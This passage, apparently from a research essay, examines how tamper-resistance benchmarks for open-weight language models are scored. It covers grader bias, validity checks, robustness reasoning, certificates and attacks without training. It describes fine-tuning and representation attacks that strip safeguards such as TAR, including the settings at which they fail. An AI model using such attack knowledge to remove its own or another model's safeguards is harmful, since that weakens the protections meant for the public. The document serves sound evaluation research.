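The same breakdown helps explain why, in TamperBench, further training as an assistant seemed to make Qwen3 models more tamper-resistant but Llama models less resistant. In the Llama family, base and assistant versions refused about equally often after an attack, but the assistant versions wrote better answers to harmful requests. In the Qwen3 family, the assistant versions refused more often after an attack and wrote poorer answers. So the Llama result seems to reflect writing ability, while at least part of the Qwen3 result reflects refusal.

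An evaluator can check for this by publishing the refusal rate and the quality grades separately. Grading the same model's answers to difficult but harmless requests would also help. If those answers are just as vague and unconvincing, the low harmfulness score probably reflects weak general ability.

### What the grader contributes

A grader with a consistent bias gives consistent scores. The table shows the average harmfulness of four models after malicious attacks, as scored by GPT-4o-mini with a rubric and by the small local model, the two graders that Hossain and colleagues used.

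| Model | Rubric grader | Local grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with CRL | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.12 |

The difference varies by 0.06 across these four models, so a gap smaller than that could depend on the evaluator's choice of grader.

The choice of grader matters less for the released TAR model, because TAR lowers average harmfulness considerably under both. With the local grader, the model averages 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. With the rubric grader, it refused 38% of the time, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Since refusals score zero, its rubric average can't be above about 0.62, while the undefended model's is 0.85. The protection is much weaker in the worst case, where the rubric score falls by only 0.12.

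The refusal rates also suggest that TAR's low score does not come entirely from resistance. If the answers it doesn't refuse to give were as good as the undefended model's, the extra refusals would lower the local grader's average from 0.76 to about 0.52. The remaining fall to 0.41 probably comes from poorer answers, which would fit the model's loss of general ability. This estimate assumes that the local grader also scores refusals close to zero.

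Agreement between these two graders is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developers of the local grader trained it on the rubric grader's scores. It probably learned some of the rubric grader's mistakes. An independently developed grader, or people grading a sample, would be a stronger check.

Evaluators can save the attacked models' responses and send the same ones to every grader without new fine-tuning. They can also add responses whose proper grade they already know, such as a confident answer with invented details or the fluent but unrelated text that SDD trains models to write. If a grader gives these responses high scores, its scores reflect style.

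### Agreement with other measures

Psychologists have long had to show that a questionnaire measures a trait such as anxiety and not a habit of agreeing with statements. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and comparing all the correlations. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with measures of the same trait that use different methods. It has discriminant validity if it agrees less with measures of other traits, even when they use the same method. Campbell and Fiske treated agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability only. Two TamperTest attacks with different batch sizes are very similar methods, so by this standard agreement between their scores is evidence only of reliability.

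Hossain and colleagues report some of the correlations this comparison needs. They ran eight attacks on six models, measured how much each attack changed each model's score on a range of tests, and calculated rank correlations over the 48 model-attack pairs.

| Tests compared | What they measure | Correlation between changes |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench | Both harmfulness | 0.71 |
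| StrongREJECT and SafetyGap | Both harmfulness | 0.66 |
| StrongREJECT and Policy-Eval | Both harmfulness | 0.54 |
| IFEval and MT-Bench | Both capability | 0.92 |
| MMLU-Pro and five other tests | Both capability, in the paper's grouping | 0.46 to 0.69 |
| MMLU-Pro and StrongREJECT | Capability and harmfulness | −0.39 |

The harmfulness tests converge to some extent (0.54), and the correlation between MMLU-Pro and StrongREJECT is weaker (−0.39), as discriminant validity requires, but the difference is small. With 48 independent pairs, the 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.7 for the first correlation and from about −0.6 to −0.1 for the second. The pairs come from only six models, so they aren't independent and the real uncertainty is larger. Hossain and colleagues call changes in safety and capability largely independent, which seems too strong for a correlation of −0.39.

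The negative sign probably arises because harsher attacks tend to raise harmfulness and reduce capability at the same time. This could hide the opposite relationship between models, where less capable ones write less harmful answers. Comparing models within each attack would separate the two effects. Six models are too few for this, however, because a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

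The five tests that move with MMLU-Pro include WMDP, the exam that TamperTest uses to measure safety. When an attack damages a model's general ability, the model's WMDP accuracy tends to fall too, and TamperTest counts that as an increase in safety. WMDP therefore behaves like a capability test in these data. It might behave differently for models whose developers had removed hazardous knowledge, because a successful attack should raise WMDP accuracy while MMLU-Pro accuracy stays level or falls. An evaluator who wants to use WMDP error as a safety score should first show that this happens in such models.

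LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, was uncorrelated with MMLU-Pro. A utility constraint based on MMLU-Pro could therefore exclude an attacked model that is still good at biology research, or keep one that has lost the skills someone planning a biological attack would need.

TamperTest and TamperBench share several models, so they can also be compared. The table shows the TRI (higher is better) and TamperBench's average harmfulness after malicious attacks, scored by the local grader (lower is better).

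| Model | TRI | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.320 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.284 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.277 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.194 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct with TAR | 0.145 | 0.41 |

The TAR model is the worst of the six by TRI and the best by harmfulness. The two benchmarks also rank the three Qwen3 models in opposite orders. Over all fifteen pairs of models, the benchmarks agree on four and disagree on eleven, so Kendall's correlation is −0.47. Two random rankings of six models would disagree at least this much about one time in seven, so there may be no real negative relationship, but there is also no sign of convergence between the benchmarks.

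The benchmarks may disagree because TamperTest measures knowledge and TamperBench measures refusal, and a model may protect one much better than the other. TAR also has separate versions for biosecurity and refusal, and the two teams may have tested different ones. Low capability is another likely cause, because it directly lowers the TRI but improves a model's TamperBench result by making its answers to harmful requests less convincing.

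Both programs let users change the tests, so an evaluator should be able to separate these causes. They could run the TamperTest attacks and score the models with StrongREJECT, then run the TamperBench attacks and score the models with WMDP-bio. If the two benchmarks agree once they measure the same safeguard, each score probably reflects that safeguard's resistance. If they still disagree, the attacks or the treatment of capability must account for much of the ranking.

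## What stability shows about the model and how far it extends

Stable scores can show something about a model, but less than the phrase "intrinsic model properties" suggests. For any setting $c$ of an attack, such as its dataset, the argument goes:

1. If the score were an artefact of $c$, changing $c$ would change the score.
2. Changing $c$ didn't change the score.
3. So the score isn't an artefact of $c$.

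If the first two statements are true, the third must be. An equivalence test can support the second. The first is harder to defend, because a small change in a setting may not reveal how much the score depends on it. TAR kept its protection in biosecurity at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.00004, so a test of only those two rates would have missed its failure at 0.000002.

The conclusion also applies only to $c$. Dahlgren and Muhamed changed only the dataset for all eleven models, so an artefact of the optimizer, the exam questions or the answer parser could have produced equally stable scores.

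### Putting numbers on the argument

Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a score reflects a real property of the model and that it is an artefact of the dataset. If the property is real, there is a 90% chance that the score will stay stable when the dataset changes, allowing for some noise. If the score is an artefact, the chance is only 20%. After seeing a stable score, the evaluator should update by Bayes' rule:

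$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{stable}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.82$$

Now suppose the possible artefact lies in the exam questions, which stayed the same. Stability is then 90% likely either way:

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{stable}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.50$$

The evaluator has learned nothing. These probabilities are invented, but they show that stable scores are evidence of a real property only to the extent that an artefact would probably have changed them. Stability under a small change to a setting is therefore weak evidence, even about that setting. If an artefact had a 70% chance of surviving the change, belief in a real property would rise only from 50% to 56%.

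An evaluator has to consider both kinds of artefact at once. The table starts with a probability of 1/2 that a stable score reflects a real property, 1/4 that it is an artefact of the dataset, and 1/4 that it is an artefact of the components that stayed fixed.

| Explanation of the score | Belief before the test | Chance of a stable score | Belief after a stable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real property of the model | 50% | 90% | 62% |
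| Artefact of the dataset | 25% | 20% | 7% |
| Artefact of a fixed component | 25% | 90% | 31% |

Stable scores make both a real property of the model and an artefact of a fixed component more likely, because both explanations predicted stability equally well. Testing more datasets can't distinguish between them. Even if the evaluator completely ruled out the dataset as the cause, the probability of a real property would rise only to 67%, and the probability of an artefact of the fixed components would stay at 33% until someone changed those components.

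"Real property of the model" also covers more than tamper resistance, such as how much biology the model knew at the start.

### Why the methods have to be independent

Philosophers of science have studied this kind of inference under the name of robustness. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes four steps that he finds in many sciences:

1. Measure or derive the same thing in several independent ways.
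2. Look for results that agree across all of them.
3. Work out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on.
4. Explain any cases where the results disagree.

Agreement between methods is more convincing when they have little in common, because they are then unlikely to all go wrong in the same way. Wimsatt uses a formula from reliability engineering to make a similar point about scientific theories. If each of $m$ independent ways of reaching a result fails with probability $p$, they all fail with probability $p^m$. Three independent methods that each mislead 20% of the time will all mislead at once 0.8% of the time. But if the methods share a component that has a 10% chance of misleading all of them, the combined risk can't fall below 10%, however many methods there are.

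Wimsatt calls the result of such a hidden connection "illusory robustness". He warns that even the best investigators can miss failures of independence for a long time.

The same issue arises when scientists derive one result from several simplified models. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* discusses an account by Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in which the models share core assumptions but differ in the simplifications they add. Agreement between the models makes it less likely that a particular simplification produced the result. It supports the conclusion that the result follows if the core assumptions are true, but only when the simplifications are independent of one another.

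Dahlgren and Muhamed's comparison of datasets supports a similar conditional conclusion. Given these exam questions, optimizer, learning rate and way of reading answers, the broad order of the models doesn't depend much on which of the four datasets the attacker uses. This result is useful, but the word "intrinsic" omits those conditions.

### The mesosome

From about 1960 to 1983, many bacteriologists believed that some bacteria contained a pouch of folded membrane called the mesosome, but their own methods had produced it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012), they could see it only with an electron microscope, which requires a vacuum, so they had to prepare the cells heavily first. They usually preserved the cells with a chemical, most often osmium tetroxide, and then either embedded them in resin and sliced them thinly or froze them quickly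 and broke them open.

Mesosomes at first appeared under a variety of conditions, and researchers thought they had important functions. Some took them for the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells. Others thought they helped separate copies of the bacterium's DNA before the cell divided.

Nanne Nanninga, then at the University of Amsterdam, began freezing and fracturing *Bacillus subtilis* cells in about 1967. As Nanninga (2023) recalls in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, he found no mesosomes in cells frozen without chemical treatment, but they appeared when he treated the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing, which suggested that the chemical was producing them. He remembers that conference audiences reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility, and that he made his 1971 paper sound less certain than he was. By the mid-1980s,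 microbiologists had concluded that mesosomes were artefacts.

Philosophers disagree about what the episode shows about robustness. Nicolas Rasmussen regards it as a test that robustness failed, in a 1993 argument that Culp (1994) summarises in *Defending Robustness*. For 15 years, microscopists had interpreted images from several preparation techniques as evidence for mesosomes, and agreement between the techniques had not protected them from the mistake. Culp replies that, on a fuller reading of the research, the more robust body of data eventually counted against mesosomes, and that microscopists were right to rely on it.

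Her reply requires some way to compare how robust two conflicting bodies of data are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has supplied such a measure, and describes two other readings of the mesosome case. Robert Hudson argues that microscopists asked whether each process gave a faithful picture, rather than counting how many methods agreed, and experiments showed that the chemicals damaged membranes. Marcel Weber sees an ordinary demonstration that the chemical caused the apparent mesosome.

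Hudson's and Weber's readings are more useful for designing a tampering test because they don't require a scale of robustness. Nanninga's comparison changed the chemical treatment, which was the step that mattered, and kept the freezing and fracturing the same. Slicing chemically treated cells in twenty more ways could have kept producing mesosomes. Likewise, an evaluator who suspects the answer parser is at fault can test that directly by running a second parser on the same saved responses, but not by adding another attack dataset.

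### What attack configurations have in common

Two attack configurations may look very different in a table of settings but depend on nearly all the same things. If they use the same exam, a model that has learned to pick the longest answer scores higher in both. A shared parser marks unreadable answers as wrong in both, and a bug in shared training code, such as RepNoise's loss on padding tokens, weakens both attacks. The data may also overlap, since several collections of biology text can contain the same papers or teach the same answers.

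The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which methods can be independent. They may rely on different physical processes, as light and electron microscopes do, or on different theoretical assumptions to interpret the data. In a tampering test, attacks would be independent in the first sense if they removed a safeguard in different ways, for example by changing the weights in one case and the internal activations in another. Scores would be independent in the second sense if they rested on different assumptions, for example if an exam score depended on wrong answers showing ignorance and a score on practical tasks didn't.

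Independence also affects how much an evaluator learns from each additional configuration. With the figures used above, one stable result raises belief in a real property from 50% to 82%, and a second, independent stable result would raise it to 95%. But suppose the second dataset resembles the first so closely that, after one stable result, another is 95% likely if the property is real and 80% likely if it is an artefact. The second result then raises belief only from 82% to 84%.

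Complete independence is rarely possible, because the evaluator has to use the same model and measure roughly the same thing. A more practical approach is to list every component that all the configurations share, think of an error in each that could produce the observed scores, and change the most suspect components first. Using another team's software, giving a different exam, and having people grade a sample of responses would each remove some of the overlap. A few runs of this kind are likely to add more evidence than running another ten datasets through the original program.

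### Whether unstable scores refute a property

Unstable scores are evidence against a general property, such as resistance to any fine-tuning attack, but they are less clearly evidence against a limited one. A watch that keeps out water at 30 metres but leaks at 100 is still water-resistant to 30 metres, and a diver would want to know both depths.

TAR's biosecurity model is similar, since it withstood full fine-tuning on several datasets but not low-rank fine-tuning. This difference is a finding about the model and a clue to how the defence works, because an explanation of TAR has to account for both results. Wimsatt includes this kind of analysis in his third and fourth steps, and he notes that disagreements between measurements can reveal something about both the object and the instruments.

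An unstable score can still come from a faulty test. Suppose an evaluator initially considers general resistance, limited resistance and a setup artefact equally likely. If scores then change a lot between configurations, the evaluator's beliefs might shift as follows.

| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of unstable scores | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| General resistance | 33% | 10% | 6% |
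| Limited resistance | 33% | 80% | 47% |
| Setup artefact | 33% | 80% | 47% |

The unstable scores almost rule out general resistance here, but they could still reflect either a real limit on the model's resistance or an artefact of the questions or software. The evaluator can check by repeating the tests with new seeds, new questions and different software. A real limit should appear again under the same attack configurations, whereas an artefact should move or disappear. Low-rank fine-tuning weakened TAR in all three subjects that Tamirisa and colleagues tested, which makes a real limit more plausible than an artefact of one exam.

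A claim that a safeguard resists a limited set of attacks is informative only if it predicts results that the developer hasn't yet seen. Otherwise, a developer could list the attacks that failed after the experiment and describe any broken safeguard as a narrow success. "Resists full fine-tuning with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00002" does make a prediction, which another researcher can test with a new dataset.

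A limited property may also be real but give little protection, because an attacker who has the weights can choose a method outside the limit. The property still provides some security if that method takes much more skill or money, but hardly any if it only requires changing one line in a configuration file.

### Attack-relative and robust certificates

Some researchers want to replace repeated testing with a mathematical guarantee. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) defines what such a guarantee would have to state. Its first author, Domenic Rosati, also led the work on RepNoise.

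Let $\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A)$ be the number of updates that attack $A$ needs, starting from released weights $\theta$, before its expected loss on the harmful data falls to a threshold $\epsilon$. Let $\gamma(\theta)$ be some quantity that describes the released model. A certificate is a function $B$ that turns this quantity into a guaranteed minimum number of updates:

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \inf_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A)$$

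The right-hand side is the time taken by the fastest attack in a family $\mathfrak{A}$. The inequality has to hold for every model in the class the certificate covers. The certificate is attack-relative if the family contains a single attack, and robust if it contains more, in which case it has to hold for every attack in the family.

Suppose three attacks need 900, 400 and 60 updates to break a hypothetical model. An attack-relative certificate for the slowest attack could guarantee 900 updates, but a robust certificate for all three could guarantee at most 60. Adding attacks to the family can only lower this limit or leave it unchanged.

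An attack that succeeds after 60 updates disproves any certificate that guarantees resistance above 60 updates for a family that includes that attack. But a failed attack doesn't show that the other attacks in the family would also fail, so stable scores can't certify robustness against a family that includes untested attacks. Stability across a few datasets may make it reasonable to expect similar results on another dataset, but it doesn't guarantee them.

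### Why missing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery

The October 2026 paper examines whether a developer could obtain a certificate by showing that the harmful information is gone. It uses mutual information as its measure, which is zero when knowing one thing does not help you predict another. The idea is attractive because filtered models have resisted long attacks.

A very small model shows why the idea fails. The input $X$ is either −1 or +1, and the harmful task is to return the input unchanged. The model's output is $aX$, and the developer releases it with $a = 0$. Its output is therefore always zero and reveals nothing about the right answer. Nor does $a$ contain any information about harmful training data, because the developer never trained it on any. The attacker's loss is

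$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

At $a = 0$ the gradient is −1. One update with a learning rate of 1 moves $a$ to 1, where the loss is zero and the model performs the task perfectly. Therefore, if a class of models contains this model and a family of attacks contains this attack, no certificate based only on mutual information can guarantee that an attack will need more than one update.

A second small model, with output $abX$, shows that recovery can also be very slow when information is missing. If $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the same attack succeeds in one update, but if $a$ and $b$ are both zero, both gradients are zero and ordinary gradient descent never changes the weights. Both versions output zero and contain equally little information, so the difference must come from how the weights respond to training.

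More generally, different sets of weights, called parameterizations, can compute the same function. The pairs $a = 0.1, b = 1$ and $a = 0.01, b = 10$ both multiply the input by 0.1, but at the same small learning rate, the first update changes the output about 100 times as much with the second pair. Since every parameterization of a function gives the same mutual information, a certificate based on mutual information can guarantee only as much resistance as the parameterization that is fastest to train has.

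These proofs are only about what a certificate can guarantee, and filtering may well still slow many attacks. The paper concludes that a guarantee also needs assumptions about the attack itself, strong enough to limit its progress at every stage.

Rosati's team also ran experiments on O'Brien and colleagues' models. They reparameterized each model, changing its weights but not what the released model computed, apart from rounding. In an attack of 293 updates with three seeds, the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one could disappear or reverse. Every comparison of attack datasets keeps the parameterization fixed, so even a long series of stable results would not have revealed this.

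The paper's introduction calls the original results "simply artifacts" of the parameterization, but the evidence is narrower, and a later passage limits the conclusion to the runs and budget tested. The attack used stochastic gradient descent, and the paper says other optimizers need their own analysis. O'Brien and colleagues attacked for up to 10,000 steps, more than thirty times as many as this attack used.

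The main comparison also sets a sped-up filtered model against an unfiltered model in its original form. The two models were almost equally accurate on the attack's training questions. On questions outside the attack data, the unfiltered model still scored higher, at 60% versus 54%, although three seeds are too few to be sure of that gap. By the paper's reasoning, a fair test of filtering would let the attacker find the fastest parameterization of each model.

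The result also makes "intrinsic model property" ambiguous, because "the model" can mean either the function from prompts to responses or the released weights. Recovery speed isn't intrinsic to the function, since two sets of weights can compute the same function and recover at different speeds. Resistance can be a property of the weights, but only relative to a particular attack or family of attacks.

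### Tampering without training

Results for fine-tuning don't necessarily carry over to other kinds of tampering. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three open-weight models against attacks that manipulate the prompt or the model's internal representations without any training. One model had undergone safety pretraining, which builds in safeguards while a model first learns from text. Another had a "self-destructive" safeguard, designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. Safeguards meant to improve resistance to fine-tuning remained brittle under these attacks, and the rate of harmful responses rose substantially.

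*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports a similar weakness in TAR and another self-destructive safeguard, though TAR generally held up better.

A plausible reason for these failures is that defences against fine-tuning mostly try to make harmful behaviour slow or difficult to learn. If the model already contains the relevant knowledge and merely refuses requests for it, an attacker may not need to teach it anything. A defence can then slow learning as designed and still leave the refusal easy to bypass.

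Removing knowledge should help more here, since an attacker can't extract knowledge the model never acquired. But this covers only the subjects the developer removed. Three models are also too few to establish which kinds of safeguard transfer best, especially when the models also differ in size and training.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing models at three levels before release, by tampering with their prompts, representations and weights. The attacks without training usually need fewer resources, so it makes sense to run them first. If one succeeds, a long study of fine-tuning can still show how the defence behaves, but it can't support a claim that the model is safe to release. If they all fail, the evaluator still needs the fine-tuning tests, because resistance to these attacks may not transfer to fine-tuning either.

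### Matching claims to tests

The table lists claims an evaluator might publish and the tests each one requires. The last column gives weaker evidence that people could easily mistake for the required tests.

| Published claim | Test it requires | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The score doesn't depend on the attack dataset | Clearly different datasets, all other settings fixed, several seeds and a margin chosen in advance | One run on each of two similar datasets |
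| Each model keeps roughly the same score | An equivalence test for each model | A small change in the average over models |
| The ranking is stable | Every model under every configuration, with a range of plausible ranks | One model at a second batch size |
| This defence adds resistance | The same base model with and without the defence, under attacks that pass a positive control | A comparison with a different release |
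| The defence withstands unfamiliar attacks | Training methods and learning rates that its developer didn't use, as well as new data | New data with the same method and learning rate |
| The model withstands an attacker with a stated budget | A search for the worst case within that budget, a limit on lost capability and new runs of the winning attack | An average over attacks |
| The score measures tamper resistance | Models that differ in resistance by design, a sham attack and a second measure with different questions and grading | A high stability coefficient |
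| The model withstands tampering in general | Separate searches for attacks on prompts, representations and weights, with the types of attack stated | Any number of fine-tuning runs |
| No attack in a stated family can succeed in fewer than $N$ updates | A mathematical proof that covers the whole family | Failed attacks, however many |
| Tamper resistance is an intrinsic property of the model | A definition of "the model" and of the attacks that count, then the tests for that narrower claim | Stable scores across four datasets |
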